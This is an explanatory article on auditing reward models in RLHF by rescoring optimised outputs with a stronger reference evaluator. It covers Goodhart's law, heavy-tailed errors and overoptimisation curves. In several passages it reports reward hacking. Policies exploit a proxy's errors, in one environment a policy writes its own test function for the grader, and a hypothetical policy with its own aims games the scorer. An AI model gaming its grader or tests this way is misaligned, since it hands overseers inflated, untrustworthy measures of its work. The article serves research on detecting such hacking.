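# Auditing reward models by rescoring optimised outputs with a stronger evaluator

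## What is a reward model, and how does rescoring test it?

A reward model is a program, usually an adapted language model, that reads a question and an answer and returns one number. The number should be high when people would like the answer and low when they wouldn't. Developers build reward models because teaching a language model to write better answers can take hundreds of thousands of judgements, far more than paid readers could deliver during a training run. So developers collect a smaller set of human judgements once, fit the reward model to it, and use the reward model to score the answers after that. Training a language model this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

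A reward model's score is a stand-in for what the designers actually want (true quality, for short), which nobody observes directly. The score approximates true quality well on some answers and badly on others. Training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers, including those that the reward model scores wrongly. To test for this, an auditor rescores answers from before and after the optimisation with a slower, more accurate evaluator, and checks whether the improvement that the reward model registered is still there.

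### From comparisons to a number

The human judgements are usually comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed hired labelers a Reddit post with two summaries of it and asked which was better. They released 64,832 of these comparisons. On a subset of them, even the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

Getting from "A beat B" to a score for A alone takes a formula, and most reward models use one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the derivation. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of two answers to the same question. The probability that a person picks A is then

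P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give 50%, and the probability climbs towards 100% as A's lead grows.

Suppose a reward model scores two answers to the question "Does Venus have a moon?" The short answer correctly says that Venus has no moon, and it scores 0.4. The long answer scores 1.9, with five confident paragraphs about a nonexistent moon named Neith, including its diameter, orbital period and year of discovery. The difference is 1.5, so the formula predicts that people will pick the long answer 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)) ≈ 82% of the time. That might be an accurate forecast for busy readers who don't look things up, but the scores are wrong as a measure of quality.

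To train such a model, developers take a language model, add a small layer that turns its internal state into a single number, and run it over the comparisons. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the answer the labeler chose. If she chose the long answer about Neith, the penalty is 0.20. If she chose the short one, it is 1.70, and the resulting adjustment narrows the long answer's lead. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change no prediction. A score of 1.9 therefore means nothing by itself, and the scores of two reward models can't be compared until they are on a common scale.

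### Two ways to push the score up

Researchers call the language model whose answers they are optimising the policy, and the score they optimise for, which takes little compute, the proxy score. The simplest way to raise the proxy score is best-of-n, which means drawing n answers to a question, scoring them all and keeping the top one. This filters the policy's answers without changing the policy. Lambert notes that chat products use related techniques in their expensive "Pro" tiers.

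Reinforcement learning changes the policy. At each step the policy writes a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The updated policy then writes the next batch. After hundreds of rounds, it can routinely produce answers that the original policy would almost never have written, which no amount of filtering could do. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), one training run of a small model had 600 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt, for a total of 307,200 scored answers.

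The usual measure of how far optimisation has moved the policy is the KL divergence. For each answer the optimised policy writes, the answer's probability under that policy is divided by its probability under the original. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio, and it is zero if the policy hasn't changed. For best-of-n it can't exceed log n − (n−1)/n, which for n = 256 is about 4.5 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). The reinforcement learning runs of Wang and colleagues went as far as 64 nats. That is about fourteen times as high, but it doesn't mean fourteen times as much optimisation, because Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable effect. They warn against using KL to compare the two methods.

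Developers commonly subtract a KL divergence penalty from the reward during training. Stiennon and colleagues included one to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and to keep its answers from drifting too far from those the reward model was trained on. The second reason implies that a reward model's scores get less trustworthy on unfamiliar answers, which is the effect an audit sets out to measure.

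### The audit in five steps

Stiennon and colleagues ran an early version of this test with people as the better evaluator. They optimised several policies against one reward model to different degrees and had labelers compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but under heavy optimisation the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences. Gao and colleagues replaced the labelers with a large reward model because measuring whole curves, rather than a few points, would have taken too many human labels. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes comparing average proxy and reference scores on held-out data as the standard method.

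In outline it goes like this:

1. Fix a set of prompts that played no part in training the reward model or the policy.
2. Collect the policy's answers to them before any optimisation.
3. Optimise against the proxy score, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and collect answers to the same prompts again.
4. Have the more accurate evaluator, the reference evaluator, score both sets of answers. The reward model scores both sets too.
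5. Put the two kinds of score on a common scale and compare the gains. The gain in proxy score minus the gain in reference score is the proxy-reference gap.

In the Venus example, the policy gives the short answer before optimisation, with a proxy score of 0.4. Optimisation then draws sixteen answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Fifteen are variants of the short answer, and the sixteenth is the essay about Neith, which is selected with a score of 1.9. The proxy score has risen by 1.5. The reference evaluator, which can consult an encyclopedia, scores the short answer 1.2 and the essay −0.8 on the same scale, a fall of 2.0. The gap between the two changes is 1.5 − (−2.0), or 3.5. If the selected answer had been a real improvement that raised the reference score by 0.5, the gap would have been 1.0, and the reference evaluator would have confirmed only a third of the proxy's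 reported improvement.

One prompt proves nothing, of course. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 for best-of-n and 500 for reinforcement learning.

The audit scores the starting answers as well as the optimised ones because a reward model might score every answer too high, which would look like exploitation if only the optimised answers were scored. Subtracting the starting scores cancels any such constant and leaves the disagreement between the reward model and the stronger evaluator that appeared during optimisation. The audit examines optimised answers because picking answers for their high scores also picks out those that the reward model has overrated.

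### What can serve as the reference evaluator

Papers often call the reference evaluator "gold", but for the audit to be useful, its scores only need to be closer to true quality than the proxy's on the answers being rescored. Greater ability, more time, better information or better tools can make its scores more accurate, and candidate evaluators differ in which of these they have.

A larger reward model's only advantage over the proxy is greater ability. Gao and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters to audit proxies of 3 million to 3 billion. Their artificial set-up was useful because the large model had also labelled the proxies' training data, so its score was the truth by definition within the experiment. Wang and colleagues averaged two reward models of 8 billion parameters and checked them against language models from an unrelated family. A larger reward model requires the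 fewest resources of any kind of reference, but it is also the most similar to the proxy.

A panel of strong language models can read more carefully and follow detailed instructions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions. The proxy was a language model, GPT-4o-mini in the weaker version, that checked each answer against a list of criteria for the question. For reference, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same criteria to the same answers, and a criterion counted as met only if all three agreed that it was. The researchers call this panel "a stronger reference, not ground truth".

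Expert evaluators bring time and working knowledge. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written code changes for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that normally grades such changes automatically. METR (2026) wasn't auditing a reward model, but the same design can be used to audit one. A maintainer can see that a change breaks something elsewhere or is too messy to keep, while the automatic grader only runs its tests. Experts also make mistakes, and these maintainers accepted just 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had merged.

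For code, the stronger evaluator may be a full test suite. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, used a programming environment in which the policy could define its own test function, which the weak grader then ran. The stronger evaluator ran the problem's real tests, which the policy could not tamper with. The weak grader here was an ordinary program rather than a learned model, but rescoring works the same way.

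The last candidate is to carry out the action and check the result. In *Trusting Imagined Futures*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied robot control, where a video model generates a clip of what a proposed movement would look like and a reward model scores the clip. For their reference, they executed the movement, mostly in a simulator, and measured what happened. Information from execution also improved the choice among five proposed movements. A reward model that saw generated clips picked the best one 33% of the time, while a model trained on recordings of the actual executions did so 51% of the time.

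Better evaluators aren't used for training mainly because they are too expensive. In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the reference judge cost twenty times as much per input token as the cheap judge. The cheap judge therefore graded every answer during training, while the reference judge graded an evaluation set every 20 steps. Having people grade every training answer is infeasible, since the single training run with 307,200 answers produced about a thousand times as many as the METR maintainers reviewed between them. By contrast, an audit with 500 prompts, scored once before training and once after, needs 1,000 reference scores.

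A developer with enough money could pay to use the better evaluator throughout optimisation, at least where it is another model, but optimisation would then push up that evaluator's score, and auditing it would require a third evaluator. Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they experimented with using some reference scores in training. For those runs, they stopped treating the reference as neutral and relied on separate judges.

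### Is the policy good, and is the reward model safe to optimise?

The same set of scores tests both the policy and the reward model, and the results can differ. Judging the policy requires only the reference scores, which show whether the new answers are better than the old ones and good enough to use. Judging the reward model also requires the proxy scores, to see how much of the proxy gain the reference evaluator confirms.

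In the unmodified training runs of Wang and colleagues, between 41% and 66% of the final proxy gain had no counterpart in the reference score, depending on the pairing of policy and reward model. That is a poor result for the reward models, but the reference score still rose and then levelled off without collapsing. For the one pairing where they report it, separate judges preferred the final answers to the starting ones about two times in three. These results support choosing the trained policy over its starting point, but not continuing to train against the same reward model, because nearly all of the proxy gain past the plateau had no counterpart in the reference score.

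The two answers can also differ when the success rate rises. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model called Robometer that scores executions from camera images. Success, the measure most people would check first, rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%. But the simulator also recorded which drawer had moved, and failures in which the robot opened the wrong one rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the researchers trained on the simulator's own record of task completion instead, success rose at least as much and wrong-drawer failures barely changed, which points to the reward model as the cause of the extra failures. They then ran the policies on a physical arm, where training against Robometer had raised success from 10.8% to 17.5% and wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%.

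## Why are the outputs with the highest proxy scores worse than they look?

A reward model can be right on average over all the answers a policy writes and still overrate most of the answers that optimisation picks. Errors in its scores are enough to cause this, even without bias. An answer can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and the highest scores usually come partly from each.

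The simplest version of the argument treats the proxy score as a sum:

proxy score = true quality + error

Suppose quality and error vary independently across answers, each following a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The error is random only in the sense that nobody knows in advance which answers have it. Scoring an answer again with the same reward model would give the same score, with the same error.

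### Selecting on the score selects on the error

Suppose best-of-n selects the output with the highest proxy score from ten samples. The proxy score has variance 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the winner's mean proxy score is 1.41 × 1.54 ≈ 2.18. Quality and error have the same distribution and count equally in the sum, so each supplies half of it on average, giving the winner a mean quality and a mean error of 1.09 each.

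The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the winner's mean proxy score rises to 3.55 and its mean quality to 1.77. The error still averages zero across all 100 answers, but its average is positive for the answer that best-of-n keeps.

Selecting directly on true quality would give a winner with a quality of 2.51 from the same hundred answers, so selecting by the proxy achieves about 71% of the quality available. More draws help less and less. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a classical bound, which states that the average highest of n standard normal values never exceeds √(2 log n). Going from 100 draws to 1,000 raises the winner's quality only from 1.77 to 2.29, and it raises the error by the same amount.

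The even split comes from the equal variances. In general, for normal quality Q and independent normal error E with means μ_Q and μ_E, the mean quality of answers with proxy score s is

μ_Q + (s − μ_Q − μ_E) × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E))

The last factor is the share of the score's variance that comes from quality, and the same share of any lead in proxy score is a real lead in quality. Gao and colleagues prove the formula and show that it holds approximately for error of any shape that stays within a narrow range. With a worse reward model, whose error variance is 3 instead of 1, the share drops to a quarter. The best-of-100 winner then has a higher mean proxy score, 5.02, but a mean quality of only 1.25.

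*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem in decision analysis. A decision maker who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate will, on average, get less than that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's illustration, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has normal noise with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of it noise. With thirty such options, it would average about 2. The shortfall shrinks when the options' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some faulty simulation results in the paper, but this pattern remained.

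Selection can also inflate scores without ranking anything. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a single proposed change that makes a system worse by an amount e, when the developer's measurement of the effect has noise of standard deviation e. The measurement is unbiased, but if the developer keeps the change only when the measured effect is positive, the measured effects of kept changes overstate the true ones by about 1.5e on average. A team that ships a new policy only when its proxy score has gone up adds the same kind of selection to whatever the optimiser did.

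### Why a fresh score corrects the estimate

Suppose the reference evaluator also makes errors:

reference score = true quality + a different error

If this second error averages zero and is independent of both the quality and the first error, it still averages zero among the best-of-n winners, because they are chosen by proxy score, which doesn't include the second error. At n = 100, the winners' mean reference score is therefore their true mean quality, 1.77, while their mean proxy score is 3.55.

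The reference score for a single winner can still be badly off, but averaging over many prompts reduces the error. With 500 prompts, the average has a standard error of about 0.06 if the second error has variance 1, and about 0.10 if it has variance 4, four times the proxy's. A rather noisy evaluator is therefore good enough for estimating the average gain, provided its errors are unrelated to the proxy's. If the evaluator shares some of the proxy's errors, even a precise one would leave a bias that adding prompts can't remove, as a later section discusses.

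A developer who knew both variances could use the formula to shrink the proxy score, without a second evaluator. That is why *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes this kind of disappointment as the easiest to overcome. In practice, estimating the error variance already requires a better measure of quality. The shrinkage would also be wrong if the proxy's errors were not independent and normal, which an audit does not need to assume.

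### What independent normal error cannot produce

In this model, expected quality rises linearly with the proxy score, though more slowly than the score itself, however far the optimisation goes. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the reference score eventually fell. They conclude that either the errors violate the model's assumptions or something else caused the fall.

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the bell curve. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied best-of-n when quality has a floor and a ceiling and the error is independent of quality. As n grows, the winner's quality climbs towards the ceiling if the error is normal, but levels off below it if the error follows a Laplace distribution, which produces extreme values more often. With either kind of error, the winner's quality never falls as n grows, however quality is distributed within its range.

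The model also implies that quality should make up the same fraction of the proxy gain at every level of optimisation, which is half in the example with equal variances. If the reference evaluator confirms half of the early gain and almost none of the later gain, as roughly happened in the training runs of Wang and colleagues, independent normal error on an open-ended scale doesn't fit the results. A plateau is weaker evidence than a fall, though, because quality may have reached its maximum, as when the answers are already correct.

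True quality can fall as the proxy score rises if the size of the reward model's error depends on the quality of the answer. Suppose half of a policy's answers are sound, with quality 1, and half contain fabrications, with quality −1. The reward model's errors are normally distributed with mean zero for both kinds, but their standard deviation is 1 for sound answers and 3 for fabricated ones, perhaps because the training data contained few fabrications like these. Among answers scoring above 1, about 66% are sound, compared with 50% of all answers. Among answers scoring above 4, only about 3% are sound, because a sound answer needs an error three standard deviations above average to score that high, while a fabricated one needs only 1.7.

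Moderate selection therefore improves the answers but strong selection ruins them, even though the reward model is unbiased on every kind of answer. Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a bounded range of quality. If the error is normally distributed and its spread is greatest at one level of quality, the selected answer's quality approaches that level as n grows. If that level is below average, best-of-n eventually does worse than choosing at random.

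### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Such failures are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that share the name. Answer length illustrates the first three well, because a reward model can easily learn a preference for long answers from comparisons that longer answers tended to win.

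Regressional Goodhart is the selection effect from the simple model. Suppose length is an imperfect sign of quality, since some long answers are thorough and others are just wordy. The longest of a hundred answers will probably be better than average, but not by as much as its length suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant call this form unavoidable because any inexact measure diverges from the goal at its highest scores.

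In extremal Goodhart, optimisation produces answers unlike those on which anyone observed the relationship between proxy score and quality. Suppose that labelers compared answers of between 50 and 300 words, and that the longer answer was better in this range. A reward model could learn from these comparisons that length is good and give its highest scores to answers of 3,000 words, even if readers would find them far too long. Gao and colleagues report seeing optimised policies write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

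Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes of extremal Goodhart, in which a proxy that works for ordinary outputs fails for extreme ones. The reward model may have learned too simple a rule, such as raising the score steadily with length when the benefit of length levels off and then declines. Or the rule may be correct until the situation changes, as when an answer exceeds an app's length limit and its ending is cut off. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp.

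A fresh score corrects this kind of error only if the second evaluator doesn't extrapolate in the same way. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which an analyst fits a straight line to past outcomes of treatments of different strengths. The line can be as accurate as you like on average over the past data, yet it predicts the most benefit at the maximum strength, where the true benefit is zero. Sample splitting, in which the analyst chooses the treatment with one half of the data and estimates its value with the other, doesn't fix this. The new data removes the luck from the estimate, but a straight line fitted to it has the same error at the maximum strength.

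The causal form requires a change in how answers are produced. Suppose longer answers tend to be better because informative answers are both longer and better. If best-of-n picks the longest of the policy's ordinary answers, it will tend to pick informative ones, and quality improves. Reinforcement learning can instead teach the policy to pad its answers, which makes them longer without making them more informative, so the added length doesn't improve quality. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the causal form for interventions like this and compare the most direct kind to a teacher changing students' grades. Gao and colleagues apply the term more loosely, including to selection, and expect the causal form's effects to look much like those of the regressional form in their data.

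In adversarial Goodhart, someone with a different goal exploits the proxy. For example, a marketing firm that supplies some of the candidate answers might know that the reward model favours length, and write very long, thorough-looking answers that recommend its own product. Length is unrelated to the product across all possible answers, but the winning answers would now tend to be both long and favourable to the product. The policy could exploit the reward model in the same way if it had its own aims and knew enough about how answers were scored. Gao and colleagues did not expect this from the GPT-3 models they used, but warned that the patterns they measured might not hold for more capable models.

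The forms often occur together, and a single preference for length could produce the first three in the same training run. Gao and colleagues suspect that the extremal form is the main cause of the falling reference scores in their experiments.

### When the errors have heavy tails

Quality can also stop improving when the errors are independent of it, if extreme errors are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. For example, a distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability is 1/x³. The normal distribution is not heavy-tailed, because its probability of exceeding x shrinks faster than any exponential.

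Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether a KL penalty, which is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable, protects against such errors. Their central theorem assumes that the proxy scores of the original policy's answers are heavy-tailed with a finite mean. Under that assumption, for any target average proxy score and any KL limit above zero, however small, some policy exceeds the target and stays within the limit.

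The proof constructs the policy by making some rare, extremely high-scoring answers a little less rare. To raise the average proxy score by at least 1, the policy could give answers scoring above 10 in 10% of cases, or answers scoring above 100 in 1% of cases, and so on. The KL divergence is roughly the new share of these answers multiplied by the logarithm of how many times more common they have become. The table gives this divergence for original scores that are standard normal, and for scores that exceed x with probability 1/x³.

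| Rare answers score above | New share of answers | KL cost, normal scores | KL cost, heavy-tailed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 5.0 nats | 0.37 nats |
| 100 | 1% | 50 nats | 0.08 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 500 nats | 0.01 nats |

A model can raise its average score by a fixed amount by occasionally giving answers with extreme scores. When scores are normally distributed, more extreme answers are so improbable to begin with that using them requires an ever larger KL divergence from the original model. When scores are heavy-tailed, the required divergence shrinks towards zero as the answers become more extreme.

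If true quality is light-tailed, a KL divergence near zero keeps average quality close to its starting value because the policy has hardly changed. The same reasoning explains why the normal column requires a large KL divergence. The proxy score can still be arbitrarily high, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. An audit could have trouble detecting this, because if one answer in a thousand is responsible for the whole gain, a sample of 500 answers has only about a 39% chance of containing one.

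The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence, in which case quality might still rise. They add that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophe.

They also prove a result for a simpler kind of optimisation, which accepts any answer whose proxy score clears a threshold. If the error is independent of quality and heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense), and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, then the average quality of accepted answers returns to that of unselected ones as the threshold rises. This happens because an enormous score almost always comes from one enormous error, so it carries no information about quality. The result needs the condition on quality's tail because, if quality had the same heavy-tailed distribution as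 the error, the swapping argument would still give each of them half of the score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are even negatively correlated among the top scores.

Best-of-n is less vulnerable to heavy-tailed rewards than training with a KL penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that, for a broad family of these rewards, the proxy gain from best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n, so the score can't become arbitrarily large while the policy barely changes. This limits the proxy score but doesn't guarantee quality. In the bounded setting of Gui and colleagues, heavy-tailed error eventually returns the best-of-n winner to average quality. In their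 simulations with up to 512 draws, quality clearly fell under the heaviest-tailed errors but not under a milder heavy-tailed distribution, whose turning point lay beyond that range.

The question for real reward models is whether their scores behave like heavy-tailed ones over the range that optimisation can reach. The scores can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because an answer of limited length has finitely many possible versions, so the scores have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores looked roughly normal for 16,000 responses from a chat model but were ambiguous for random strings of text. The smaller model's scores for random strings looked roughly normal.

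Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, the study also included a direct search for high-scoring text. The best text found scored about 2.2, against 0.3 for the chat model's ordinary output, but it was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The theorem requires the opposite, a large gain for little divergence. However, the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

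Zhang and colleagues likewise describe the scores of common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, but find that a policy trained to exploit a reward model's flaws can make its scores heavy-tailed. Gui and colleagues checked for failures among the top-scoring answers instead of studying the tails. Across 65 pairings of a task and a learned reward model, such failures were rare, and all were in code generation. However, they used only 32 answers per prompt, and they show that a flaw confined to the top 0.1% of answers hardly affects best-of-n until n approaches 1,000.

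Tails may also differ between prompts. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, measured the upper end of the score distribution separately for 500 prompts and found wide variation. They use "heavy tail" in a different sense, to mean that many answers score near the maximum of a bounded scale, but the variation is still a reason to be careful with tests that pool prompts.

On this evidence, heavy tails are not the best explanation for the falls in quality that experiments have measured. Kwa and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the results of Gao and colleagues. If error had been light-tailed and independent of quality, quality could have kept rising, so they infer that the two were not independent and that the features which earned undeserved points also made the answers worse. That fits the extremal explanation, since a reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers depend on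 what those answers are like. Kwa and colleagues also mention two other possible explanations, that a better search might find heavy-tailed scores in the open reward models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors while the open ones don't.

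## What happens to quality as optimisation goes further?

In most experiments, quality improves at first and then either levels off or falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. A developer therefore can't rely on the proxy score alone to decide when to stop. Researchers have measured where the turning point comes and what affects it, mostly by using a large reward model instead of people to judge quality.

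### A rise and fall in human preferences

Labelers in the study by Stiennon and colleagues liked the summaries more after light optimisation but less after heavy optimisation. The researchers controlled the degree of optimisation with the KL penalty, and one of their policies reached a KL divergence of about 250 nats. The reward model predicted continued improvement even as the labelers' preference fell.

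ROUGE, a formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one, is a much cruder proxy but gave the same pattern. When the researchers ran best-of-n with up to 2,048 draws, the quality of summaries selected by ROUGE peaked after fewer draws than with the learned reward models, and at a much lower level. They also found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning gave summaries of similar quality at the same average reward, although reinforcement learning had moved the policy further.

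### Two formulas for the curve

Gao and colleagues, who used a large reward model in place of people, measured enough points on the curve to fit a formula. This reference model came from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following system. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always counting the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They trained the proxies on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing, then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy. They shifted and scaled the reference scores so that the unoptimised policy averaged 0 and the scores had a variance of 1.

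Two formulas fitted the average reference score R, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Each method and each reward model has its own α and β. Roughly, α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the score peaks.) The score returns to its starting value at d = α/β, where the distance is twice and the KL four times what they were at the peak.

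If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the score peaks at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n−1)/n. For best-of-1,000, this is 6.908 − 0.999 ≈ 5.9 nats. Its square root gives d ≈ 2.43, so the score is 2.43 × (1 − 0.25 × 2.43) ≈ 0.95.

| Draws per prompt | KL (nats) | d | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
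| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

With these invented numbers, ten draws already give 83% of the best possible gain. Quality also falls slowly, because each further nat requires nearly three times as many draws.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.24, the score peaks at 1.08 when d = e^1.5 ≈ 4.5, or about 20 nats. It returns to zero at about 148 nats.

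The evidence for the best-of-n formula is unusually good. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning wasn't tested on later data in this way, and it can't be right near d = 0, where it implies an infinite slope. The researchers found no formula that fit the proxy scores well, which grow roughly in proportion to d.

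These curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can look different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 picked "A sponge", which has a reference score of 0.48. Best-of-100 picked a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score almost four times as high as the sponge's but a reference score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 picked a description of a pothole, with a reference score of 0.55. The reference model also made a mistake here, because it scored the pothole above the sponge, which is the right answer.

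### What moves the peak

A larger proxy gives a later and higher peak. For best-of-n, both coefficients change smoothly with the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across all sizes, so only β fell as the proxy grew. Small changes in β can move the peak a lot because β is in an exponent in the formula for the peak's position. In the example above, lowering β from 0.24 to 0.20 moves the peak from 20 nats to 55 and raises the score there from 1.08 to 1.48.

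More preference data also helps, but only past a threshold. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons made a large difference, but training on the same comparisons four times did not. The researchers warn that some of their other internal results contradicted the finding that this threshold is the same for large and small proxies.

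Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher reference score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. Both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and reference scores, so the more capable policy did not seem to find the proxy's errors sooner. This comparison covered only two sizes.

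Training with a KL penalty reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but no measurably higher reference score. The penalty only made the policy settle earlier on the same curve of reference score against divergence, which stopping training early would also have done. Gao and colleagues note that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

### Does the curve always have one peak?

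Quality also rises and then falls when training uses no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods train the policy directly on human comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters with three such methods and seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 then compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones. As the KL divergence increased, GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries more often at first and then less often. Runs with weak penalties often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data.

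The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic in d, which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the general shape is better established than either exact formula. However, the largest model showed little or no fall in quality with IPO, a method that aims for a fixed margin between the two answers instead of an ever larger one.

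Quality doesn't have to fall when the proxy is imperfect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, a proxy score that is always too high by the same amount. This proxy still ranks every answer correctly, so using it for best-of-n never lowers quality on average.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) says that as n increases in best-of-n, quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. It presents a theorem that no other shape is possible as long as quality is bounded, but this is too strong. Suppose an answer is good if its proxy score is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. The chance that best-of-n picks a good answer is 40% at n = 1, 61% at n = 3, 5% at n = 45 and 99% at n = 5,000, so quality rises, falls and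 then rises again.

If average quality has a single peak as the proxy percentile increases, the best-of-n curve has at most one peak. Many reward models may satisfy this condition. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took labels from a larger reward model, flipped a quarter of them, and trained proxies with 44 million parameters on the result. Quality rose and then fell in some runs. In others, the proxy disagreed with the reference from the start, and quality was highest with no optimisation.

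### How much the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If developers train the reward model on M comparisons and allow the policy a KL divergence of K, the achievable gain in reference score grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of K and log M limits quality. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation is useless. More data helps only if the policy can move far enough to use it.

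The argument assumes, for simplicity, that the reference scores of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It also assumes that each prompt makes a random fraction p of the answers relevant. The proof gives two separate upper bounds on the gain.

The KL ceiling exists because a policy can beat the average score only by shifting probability towards high-scoring answers. When scores are normally distributed, these answers become rare so quickly that a KL divergence of K nats allows a gain of at most σ√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of the scores.

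The data ceiling depends on how many answers the comparisons cover. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers. The data carries no information about any other answer, so picking one outside the data gives the average score. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best of the roughly 2pM answers that are both relevant and in the data. The highest of m normal draws averages at most σ√(2 log m), and the exact bound for the data is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

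To show that policies can get close to these upper bounds, Aouad and colleagues rank about √(2M) answers by comparing every pair. A policy that picks the top relevant answer then comes within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound when M and K are large. The result still holds with noisy labels, because each answer is compared many times and the noise averages out.

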